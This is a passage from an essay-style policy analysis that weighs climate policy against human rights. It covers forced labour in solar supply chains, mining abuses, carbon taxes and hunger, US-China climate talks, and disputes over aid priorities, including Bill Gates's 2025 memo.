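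Amartya Sen compared China with Kerala, an Indian state that relied on girls' schooling, health care and voluntary contraception. In 1979 women had 3.0 children on average in Kerala and 2.8 in China. By 1991 the averages were 1.8 in Kerala and 2.0 in China. Kerala was unusually well educated, so other places might not have matched it, but an experiment in a much poorer district also suggests that voluntary programmes can lower fertility. From 1977, in the Matlab area of Bangladesh, women health workers visited homes in about half of 141 villages and offered a choice of contraceptives. Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz found that by 1982 fertility in those villages was about 15 per cent lower than in the others, and that the gap persisted until 1996.

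Lazar and Wallace cited Mittiga's remark that policies "limiting reproduction" may become necessary, and placed it in the tradition that led to China's one-child policy. Mittiga objected that he had meant free contraception, tax incentives, and better education and jobs for women, so both sides reject force. Budolfson and Spears found that even successful voluntary programmes cut emissions slowly.

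### Solar panels and forced labour

Solar panels are a harder case, because the world needs them in large numbers and a repressive state dominates their production. In 2021 Laura Murphy and Nyrola Elimä of Sheffield Hallam University traced the industry's supply chains and named 11 companies that had taken part in state "labour transfers". These programmes move Uyghurs and other minorities into factory jobs, and people who refuse risk being treated as extremists. In August 2022 the UN human rights office said that the programmes appeared to involve elements of coercion.

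Greve's argument that these panels also harm the climate because coal powers the factories is weak. The International Energy Agency calculated in 2022 that a typical panel offsets its manufacturing emissions in four to eight months, and panels last for 25 years or more. Panels made with forced labour do cut emissions, so the question is how much it costs to buy panels made without it.

The United States provides the best evidence. In June 2021 it banned imports from a large Xinjiang silicon producer, and in December Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. Since June 2022 the law has presumed that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise. Customs officers stopped more than 1,000 shipments of solar equipment in the first four months. American solar installations fell by 16 per cent in 2022, then rose by about half to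 a record in 2023. An unrelated tariff investigation also frightened importers in 2022, so the law caused only part of the delay, which lasted about a year.

The lasting cost is the higher price of polysilicon made outside China. In 2024 and 2025, it sold for about $20 a kilogram, while Chinese polysilicon sold for about $5. A panel needs roughly two grams for each watt of capacity, so the difference comes to about 3 cents a watt. Large solar plants cost about 70 cents a watt to build on average worldwide, so the premium is about 4 per cent of the building cost. American buyers pay a much larger premium for panels, but mainly because of tariffs that would apply however the workers were treated.

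Supply limits a boycott of Chinese polysilicon more than price does. Factories outside China can make enough for perhaps 70 gigawatts of panels a year, while the world installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024. If every country refused Chinese polysilicon, solar construction would fall sharply until new factories opened. Most Chinese polysilicon now comes from outside Xinjiang, but external auditors cannot work freely in China, and buyers cannot easily check whether a factory in another region has taken workers transferred from Xinjiang.

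It is also unclear how much the American ban has helped Uyghurs. Xinjiang's share of world polysilicon fell from about 45 to about 35 per cent by 2022, but Murphy and colleagues found in 2023 that several manufacturers had set up separate supply chains, sending clean panels to the United States and the rest to other markets. A ban by one country can therefore shift sales to other buyers without changing workers' lives.

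That is a reason for other buyers to join in. Britain's promise of a ban for Great British Energy became a legal duty in May 2025, when Parliament passed the company's founding act. The company must try to keep slavery out of its supply chains, but the duty does not cover private developers, who build most British solar farms. The European Union's ban is wider. From December 2027, member states must keep any product made with forced labour off their markets, wherever it was made. Unlike the American law, the EU regulation does not presume that goods from Xinjiang are made with forced labour, so officials will have to prove their case in a region where they cannot investigate.

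### Minerals

Batteries, cables and turbines also need copper, lithium, nickel and cobalt, and mining has a long record of abuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre tracks allegations against mines that produce these and other transition minerals. It recorded 834 from 2010 to the end of 2024, 156 of them in 2024. The allegations include water pollution, attacks on campaigners, deaths at work and land seizures.

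The count includes only abuses that journalists and local groups manage to report, so mines in countries where people are afraid to complain may appear to have few. It also covers metals with many other uses, such as copper, which would be mined even without wind farms. Coal and oil extraction harm workers and neighbours too. The total therefore doesn't show whether an energy transition produces more abuse than continuing to burn fossil fuels.

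Much of the alleged harm is avoidable. Mines can make tunnels safer, treat waste water and pay proper wages and still produce the metal, though at a higher price. Manufacturers can also sometimes switch to other metals. Lithium iron phosphate batteries, which contain no cobalt or nickel, supplied nearly half the electric-car market in 2024, and they reduce the need for cobalt from Congolese mines where children work.

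Mining companies can pay miners more, but a landowner's refusal of consent is harder to accommodate, because a company cannot dig an open pit beneath a sacred site without destroying the site. John Owen and colleagues examined about 5,100 mining projects for transition minerals in 2022 and found that 54 per cent were on or near Indigenous peoples' land. If the owners refuse, the alternatives are another deposit, recycling or using less metal. The available substitutes for copper work less well.

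### Carbon taxes and hunger

A carbon tax can threaten the right to food, even though it seems far from coercion of this kind. Hasegawa and colleagues (2018) used eight economic models of world agriculture to compare how warming and efforts to limit it would affect hunger. In their middle scenario for population and income, warming added about 24 million people to those at risk of hunger in 2050. A uniform carbon price strict enough to keep warming below 2°C added about 78 million.

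A uniform tax raises farming costs because it covers methane from cattle and rice fields and nitrous oxide from fertiliser. It also makes land more valuable for forests and fuel crops, which compete with food crops. Wealthy shoppers barely notice the higher food prices, but poor families in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa already spend much of their income on food. The models differed widely, and some projected almost no extra hunger. The comparison also stops at 2050, before most of the damage from continued warming would occur, so it doesn't show that warming is better for the hungry in the long run.

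The 2018 models assumed that a Malawian farmer would pay the same tax rate as a German steelworks and that nothing would be spent to protect the poor. In 2019 Shinichiro Fujimori and colleagues estimated that carelessly designed climate policies could put 160 million more people at risk of hunger by 2050, and that avoiding this would cost about 0.18 per cent of world output. Protecting the poor would take only a small part of the money the policy raises and spends.

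In 2021, Bjoern Soergel and colleagues tested whether sharing out carbon revenue could prevent climate policy from increasing poverty. They projected that about 350 million people would be living in extreme poverty in 2030 if past trends continued, and that climate policies strict enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would add 50 million. If each government shared its carbon revenue equally among its citizens, 6 million fewer people would be in extreme poverty than without the policies. Equal sharing helps poorer households because richer ones burn more fuel and pay more tax but receive the same dividend. Poorer countries have less revenue to share, and a substantial reduction in poverty in sub-Saharan Africa would also require money from abroad.

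On these figures, governments can adopt a strict climate policy and still feed people, provided the dividend reaches them, as the models assume. Where rural areas lack working bank accounts or honest officials, a state might collect the tax long before it could return the revenue. It could reasonably exempt food production until it is able to pay the dividend, accepting somewhat higher emissions.

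### What silence bought from Beijing

When Kerry spoke of tough choices in 2021, the argument for keeping quiet about Xinjiang depended on a prediction that Beijing would otherwise refuse to cooperate on climate. The five years since allow a rough check of that prediction. The table shows the climate talks alongside U.S. actions on human rights and Taiwan.

| Date | Climate talks | Human rights and security |
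|---|---|---|
| March–April 2021 | Joint statement in Shanghai | The US, EU, Britain and Canada sanction officials over Xinjiang |
| June 2021 | Talks continue | US import ban on a Xinjiang silicon producer |
| November 2021 | Joint declaration in Glasgow | Forced-labour bill still before Congress |
| December 2021–June 2022 | Talks continue | The bill becomes law and takes effect |
| August 2022 | Beijing suspends the talks | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan |
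| November 2022 | Biden and Xi agree in Bali to resume | The forced-labour law stays in force |
| November 2023 | Sunnylands statement, California | The law stays in force |
| 2025–26 | Talks lapse under Donald Trump | The law stays in force |

Beijing complained about the solar sanctions but still signed the Glasgow declaration five months after the import ban. It broke off climate talks because of Taiwan, about six weeks after the much broader forced-labour law took effect. The timing suggests that Beijing was willing to withhold climate cooperation over sovereignty, and that American measures against forced labour did not provoke the same response. It does not prove that criticism did no harm, because nobody knows what Beijing would have offered if Washington had been less critical.

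The talks produced some results. At Glasgow, China promised a plan on methane, which it published two years later without a numerical target. At Sunnylands, the US and China backed tripling the world's renewable capacity by 2030 and agreed that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. Weeks later, the UN summit in Dubai used similar language when it called for a transition away from fossil fuels.

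China continued to act after the talks lapsed. Howe (2025), a Reuters correspondent, reports that in September 2025 China promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035, its first pledge to reduce them. By then the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. The pledge fits Winston Lord's forecast that China would cut emissions for its own reasons. China also supplied most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so it stood to gain from the transition.

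The pledge was modest, however, and some analysts had thought a cut of 30 per cent feasible. A working relationship might have produced a stronger pledge. Danny Russel, who opposed giving way to Beijing's ultimatums, told Axios in 2021 that it would still be a "catastrophic mistake" for the United States to give up working with China's leaders on climate. From 2021 to 2023, Washington kept a channel open to Beijing without going completely quiet on human rights.

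Clinton's gentler approach in 2009 is no better evidence for silence. The Copenhagen summit that December ended without a binding treaty. Many other disputes contributed to that outcome, so it cannot show that her restraint failed, but defenders of restraint still lack a clear example of a climate concession that it secured.

### Where a conflict remains

The dam programme replaces about 5 terawatt-hours of coal power a year over 50 years. Roughly 3 gigawatts of solar panels could generate the same amount, and China alone installed that much solar capacity every four days in 2024. Buying the panels with polysilicon from outside China would add about $90 million to the cost, or $900 for each villager who could then stay in their home. Replacing the panels once would double this extra cost. The order would use only a few per cent of the polysilicon made outside China each year.

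Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the government would also need batteries, wind power or links to a neighbour's grid. A dam can store water and release it when power is needed, and a small, poor country with no windy land and no friendly neighbour might find that hard to replace. But large dams are seldom quick to build. Atif Ansar and colleagues examined 245 of them in 2014 and found that on average they cost 96 per cent more than planned and took 44 per cent longer to build.

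Removing the villagers is therefore unnecessary for most countries. A conflict could remain if a country has no other clean source of steady power, or if the only workable copper deposit lies beneath land whose owners refuse to sell. Buyers everywhere also face a temporary conflict over solar silicon, because the supply whose origin they can verify is too small for the pace of construction needed to limit climate change. Governments could shorten this conflict by paying for new factories now, while continuing to buy some panels whose origin they cannot verify.

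Some of the remaining conflicts exist only because richer countries will not pay to remove them. Without aid to feed its farmers, a poor government may have to choose between taxing their fuel and missing its climate target. If no bank will lend it the money for wind farms and batteries, it may also have to choose between evicting the villagers from a valley and burning coal. These choices are real for that government, even though the world as a whole could avoid them.

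## Whether the word "existential" distorts other priorities

The money that would spare the villagers has to come from budgets that also pay for vaccines, schools and human-rights work. Critics of the word "existential" think it leads governments and donors to divide that money badly. They argue that the word puts a danger ahead of everything else, however unlikely that danger is. They also argue that alarm about extinction draws attention and money away from needs that are already urgent. Finally, they say that people who rank dangers by whether they could end humanity neglect the ones that could not, including most of the harm that warming will do.

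The complaints can conflict. Funders may spend too much on climate change if they believe it threatens extinction, or too little if they have decided it doesn't.

### Priority over everything else

People who call a danger existential seldom say how probable it is. Ord's 1 in 1,000 and Halstead's 1 in 50,000 are estimates of the same danger, and the word can be used at either probability. Floyd's conditions require a danger to be sufficiently probable, but speakers at summits and protests don't apply them.

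Mike Hulme, a geographer at the University of Cambridge, has objected for years to the priority that such language gives to climate. In *Three Tough Truths About Climate*, Hulme (2025) writes that climate change is a real risk but "a relative one". He thinks global temperature is a poor policy target and that governments should pursue wider aims, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which also cover poverty, health and schooling.

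Hulme argued in a 2019 essay that climate emergency politics is dangerous because a government that declares an emergency tends to judge every policy by one number and one deadline. Such a government could meet a temperature target and still leave people worse off, for example by relying on geoengineering while it kept burning coal. The uniform carbon price that Hasegawa and colleagues modelled would also meet its target but put 78 million more people at risk of hunger.

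In *Climate Change Isn't Everything* (2023), Hulme criticises the habit of explaining wars, migration and poverty mainly by the climate. Politicians and journalists, for example, had blamed the Syrian civil war partly on a drought that drove farmers into the cities. In 2017 Jan Selby, Hulme and two colleagues examined the evidence and found no reliable support for the claims that the drought caused migration on the scale alleged or that the migrants helped to start the uprising. The mistake matters for human rights because blaming the drought draws attention away from a government that shot and tortured protesters.

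Defenders of urgent climate policy can reply that governments still spend far too little on the danger, whatever they call it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of harm. Carbon taxes and trading schemes cover little more than a quarter of world emissions, at an average price of about $19 a tonne, or roughly $5 for the average tonne emitted. Regulations and subsidies help, but probably not enough to close the gap. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that developing countries will need at least $310 billion a year by 2035 to adapt to warming. In 2023 they received $26 billion in international public money for adaptation.

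The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks alarm has already produced too much climate spending. But it doesn't rebut Hulme, because a cause can deserve much more money without deserving priority over every other cause. The $190 estimate also comes mainly from ordinary losses, such as heat deaths and damaged harvests, and doesn't depend on a risk of extinction.

### Harms that fall short of extinction

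Longtermist funders can pass over a danger because it is "not existential". The Future Fund, which FTX's founder and colleagues launched in 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, left climate change off its list of interests. Halstead, having put the extinction risk from warming so low, concluded that other problems were more pressing.

Governments and companies already spend vast sums on clean energy, so an extra million dollars may achieve more in a neglected field such as pandemic preparation. A funder can believe this and still regard climate change as terrible. But a funder who compares only whole fields can miss good projects within them. Some climate research is neglected too, including research on how warming might lead to war between nuclear powers.

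The more serious mistake is to assume that only extinction matters on a scale of thousands of years. Much of the warming from carbon dioxide will last that long. Suppose it lasts 10,000 years, during which a trillion people live, and reduces each person's lifetime well-being by 1 per cent. On the total view, that loss equals 10 billion lives, as much as a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing 10 trillion future people. If Halstead's lower estimate of the extinction risk is right, a loss of 0.02 per cent per person would be as bad as that risk. The true loss could be much smaller, since people may adapt long before the 10,000 years are up or learn to remove the carbon, but a longtermist still can't dismiss climate change merely by showing that humanity would survive it.

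Correcting this mistake also helps the dams' defenders. If the dams avoid 1/8,000 of future emissions, and the lasting harm falls in proportion, they save the equivalent of 1.25 million lives, enough to satisfy the rule of ten lives per person displaced. But each future person would gain the equivalent of less than an hour of life. On the views that Curran and Heikkinen defend, claims to an extra hour of life don't count against a villager's claim to a home, however many people have them.

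Indigenous writers have a different objection to ranking dangers by whether they could cause extinction. McLaughlin cites the philosopher Kyle Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, among those who point out that many Indigenous peoples have already suffered the mass death, loss of land and destruction of culture that people now fear for humanity. In 1838, for example, American militiamen marched about 850 Potawatomi from Indiana to Kansas, and more than 40 died on the way. Calling climate change the first threat to everything people value overlooks those who have already lived through such losses, and often the governments that caused them.

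The complaint applies to the valley, because an official who compares dangers by how much they change the odds of human extinction will give no weight to the loss of the villagers' language and shrines. McLaughlin has reservations about the term "existential risk" partly for this reason.

Talking about a threat to the whole species can also make it harder to discuss blame. Ord thinks it would be "a disaster" if protecting humanity's future became a partisan issue, but writers on climate justice think the question of who caused the problem is central. McLaughlin sets MacAskill's remark that "we are making great progress on climate change" beside Shue's description of the same political record as "shamefully and pathetically unambitious". MacAskill was comparing present emissions with what once seemed likely, while Shue was comparing governments' actions with their duties.

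Saab (2023) argues in *Discourses of Fear on Climate Change in International Human Rights Law* that human-rights advocates often present climate change itself as the perpetrator of human-rights harms, and so obscure which countries and companies caused it and who bears the burden. She accepts that fear of climate change has a sound scientific basis, but objects that a frightened audience may disengage, turn against climate policy or reach for a quick technical fix.

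The International Court of Justice used the word "existential" too, but it also said how an injured state could hold a particular polluter responsible.

### Whether alarm crowds out other worries

Psychologists call the idea that one fear displaces another the "finite pool of worry". If people can worry only so much, frightening them about climate change might make them care less about prisoners or malaria. Most tests have instead looked at whether other crises make people care less about the climate.

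Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, questioned the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Their perception of the seriousness of climate change hardly shifted, and 55 per cent thought it a bigger threat to the world than COVID-19, while 33 per cent thought the reverse. Yet the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same pattern across several countries, where attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

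War doesn't reliably displace climate worry either. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023. People who said the war had changed their lives completely had 2.35 times the odds of being highly worried about dangerous weather from climate change, compared with the people it had affected least. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether the war made them more worried or whether anxious people give higher answers to both questions.

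Other studies have found that one problem can partly displace another. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention research in Britain and the United States linking recessions to lower concern about the climate. They also cite an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans who read about COVID-19 or Russian aggression as well as the climate supported climate policies less than those who read about the climate alone. This suggests that people may keep worrying about a problem but become less willing to pay for it.

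Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante?*, tested whether stronger words make people care more about the climate by showing 2,333 people mock news posts that used "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The wording made no difference to people's fear, hope, support for climate policies or plans to take political action, though "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and less worth reporting (Axios, *What moves the climate communications needle*, 2021). The content of the posts mattered more. News about the effects of warming increased fear and weakened people's belief that they could do anything about it, compared with news about climate action (New Statesman, 2021).

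A later survey of 5,137 Americans produced a similar result. The USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* reports that stronger terms did not increase people's sense of urgency or willingness to act. About 70 per cent said they were concerned about "climate change", against 65 per cent for "crisis" or "emergency", according to Grist. Neither experiment used the word "existential" or mentioned extinction, and years of exposure might have effects that a single post does not. Still, the results give little reason to think that stronger words win support or cause panic.

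The most direct test of the claim that existential framing distracts from other problems comes from research on artificial intelligence. People who worry about biased algorithms and misinformation often complain that talk of AI wiping out humanity diverts attention from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

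The catastrophic headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and people in every group thought those harms more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was only borderline significant, and the third and largest experiment did not reproduce it.

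These experiments can't show what happens to budgets. A respondent can worry about extinction and biased algorithms at the same time, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both. Officials and editors also choose which subjects to raise at all, as the organisers of the 2021 letter on China did when they left out Xinjiang, though they may have cared about the Uyghurs as much as ever. And reading five headlines is much weaker exposure than hearing a movement repeat the same message for years.

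### What happened to the money

In the UN climate convention of 1992, rich countries promised poorer ones "new and additional" money, meaning they would not pay for climate projects by cutting other aid. On a strict reading, they have largely broken that promise. The charity CARE calculated in 2023 that about 93 per cent of the climate finance rich countries reported for 2011 to 2020 came out of development aid. CARE counted money as additional only if a donor had already met the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income, which few countries meet. Its figure shows that climate projects share a budget with health and schools, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to clinics.

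Recent totals are just as hard to interpret. Public climate finance exceeded $100 billion in both 2023 and 2024, according to *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026* (2026) by NRDC, an American environmental group. Rich countries' total aid fell by about 7 per cent in 2024, so climate's share of public support probably grew. But much of the fall in aid came from lower spending on Ukraine and on refugees inside donor countries, and climate projects did not cause those cuts. Much climate finance also consists of loans that governments must repay from electricity sales, and a health ministry could hardly use such loans to give away vaccines.

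The steep aid cuts of 2025 did not move money from health to the climate. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated in July that health aid would fall by 21 per cent that year to about $39 billion, mainly because the United States was cutting more than $9 billion. The Trump administration was also abandoning climate finance. Britain announced that it would reduce aid from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence.

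The World Bank's climate target is a clearer case of a fixed priority. The bank first aimed to devote 35 per cent of its annual financing to climate, and its president, Ajay Banga, raised this to 45 per cent in 2023. According to ESG Today's *World Bank Drops Climate Finance Target Under U.S. Pressure*, its climate finance grew from $17 billion in 2020 to more than $39 billion in 2025, when it made up 48 per cent of the total. Of the 2025 amount, $16.6 billion was for adapting to warming and $22.6 billion for cutting emissions.

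In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that the World Bank's climate finance target "distorts economic decision making" and took the bank away from its core mission (Argus Media, *World Bank to drop climate finance targets*, 2026). On 29 June the bank announced that it would retire the target, though it extended the rest of its climate plan (The Straits Times, *World Bank to drop climate lending goal*, 2026). WRI's *World Bank Extends Climate Change Action Plan* (2026) reports that Russia and Saudi Arabia supported the American demand, while a bloc of nearly 100 countries, many of them developing, wanted the bank to keep its climate finance commitments.

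Bessent is partly right, because a lender that must reach 45 per cent has a reason to prefer a mediocre climate project to an excellent school. But the bank counts "co-benefits", the part of a project's cost that cuts emissions or helps people cope with warming, so a flood-resistant school can count towards both the target and education. Banga similarly said in 2025 that the focus on climate did not distract from ending poverty, according to Devex's *World Bank’s Ajay Banga defends climate strategy ahead of Spring Meetings*.

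Bessent also wanted the bank to finance more oil, gas and coal, so the quarrel was largely about the kind of energy that poor countries should buy. An American victory does not guarantee more money for clinics. Climate lending may not fall either, since the bank says borrowers will decide. In *The significance of the World Bank's climate retreat*, Thomas (2026), who once ran the bank's evaluation group, still regards the decision as a reversal of priorities. He argues that if the bank weakens its climate commitment, the case for a separate green bank becomes stronger.

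### Bill Gates and the scientists

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published a memo called *Three tough truths about climate*. Gates (2025) argues that climate change will have serious consequences but "will not lead to humanity's demise". He thinks a "doomsday view" has made climate campaigners concentrate too much on near-term emissions and has diverted money from better ways of helping people in a warming world. He wants governments to judge their climate policies by human welfare more than by temperature.

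Gates's main evidence is a comparison of deaths. Heat kills about 500,000 people a year, and natural disasters directly kill 40,000 to 50,000. Health problems linked to poverty, such as malaria, tuberculosis and complications of childbirth, kill about 8 million. He also cites research by the Climate Impact Lab, which found that expected economic growth in poor countries would more than halve projected deaths from climate change. He concludes that better health and farming are among the best forms of adaptation. He still supports cutting emissions, and asks governments and investors to make clean technologies as cheap as dirty ones.

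Hulme agreed with Gates completely. Four climate scientists mostly disagreed with Gates in a webinar on his memo, published as Covering Climate Now's *The Bill Gates Memo* (2025). Katharine Hayhoe of Texas Tech University accepted that humanity would survive and said she had never seen a scientific paper predicting extinction from climate change in this century or the next couple. She called the doomsday view a straw man, because scientists say that suffering grows with each tenth of a degree of warming. Daniel Swain of the University of California objected to treating "totally fine" and the end of humanity as the only possibilities, since a great many bad outcomes lie in between.

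Hayhoe is right about scientists, but some activists do hold the view Gates attacks. McLaughlin quotes Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, who wrote in 2019 that human extinction largely depended on whether societies made revolutionary changes within a decade. It is less clear that these activists caused the emphasis on near-term emissions. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so anyone who wants to limit ordinary harms from heat and flooding also has a reason to cut emissions soon. Gates offers no evidence that fear of extinction produced the targets he criticises.

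One of his examples is also weak. He describes a poor country, evidently Sri Lanka, that banned synthetic fertiliser to cut emissions and suffered a food crisis, but its president defended the 2021 ban largely on health grounds, and the country was running out of foreign currency to pay for imports. The Deccan Herald's *Bill Gates says climate change will not lead to humanity’s demise* (2025) pointed out a larger gap in the memo, which does not address tipping points, such as the loss of ice sheets, that could make present death rates a poor guide to the future.

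Hayhoe also rejected the idea that climate is one more bucket for donors to fill after poverty and disease. She called it "the hole in every other bucket", because warming worsens hunger, illness and poverty. This is a good reason to cut emissions, but it doesn't settle how to spend the next dollar of aid. Lower emissions in 2050 won't save a child who will die of measles next year without a vaccine.

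Gates's case is strong on that narrower question, as the dams show. On Bressler's central estimate, they would prevent about 56,000 deaths from heat and cold. Gates puts the cost of saving a life with vaccines at between about $1,000 and $5,000, so a vaccination programme might save as many people for $280 million or less, without anyone having to leave the valley. Building the equivalent solar plants would cost roughly $2 billion. The comparison leaves out the other harms of emissions and the value of the electricity, and a vaccination fund may not find that many lives to save at that price. But a donor with a limited grant who cares only about saving lives should probably start with vaccines.

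Zeke Hausfather of the research group Berkeley Earth partly agreed, saying that in the poorest countries more of the money now spent on cutting emissions could perhaps go to adaptation or disease. But he denied that cutting climate spending would free up money for health. The world spent about $2 trillion on clean energy in the year before the memo, mostly in middle-income countries, and governments that cancel wind farm subsidies do not usually spend the savings on malaria programmes.

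Gates's argument is weaker if it covers everything that rich countries owe. He says that governments should deal with climate, disease and poverty "in proportion to the suffering they cause", and should also spend where each dollar helps most. Those rules can conflict, since the problem that causes the most suffering may be expensive to solve. Both also leave out who caused the suffering. On Caney's view, a country whose emissions destroy people's food supply or health can't make up for it by vaccinating children somewhere else. Governments can follow Gates's advice in their aid budgets without reducing what emitters owe, as long as they pay for emission cuts and compensation from other funds.
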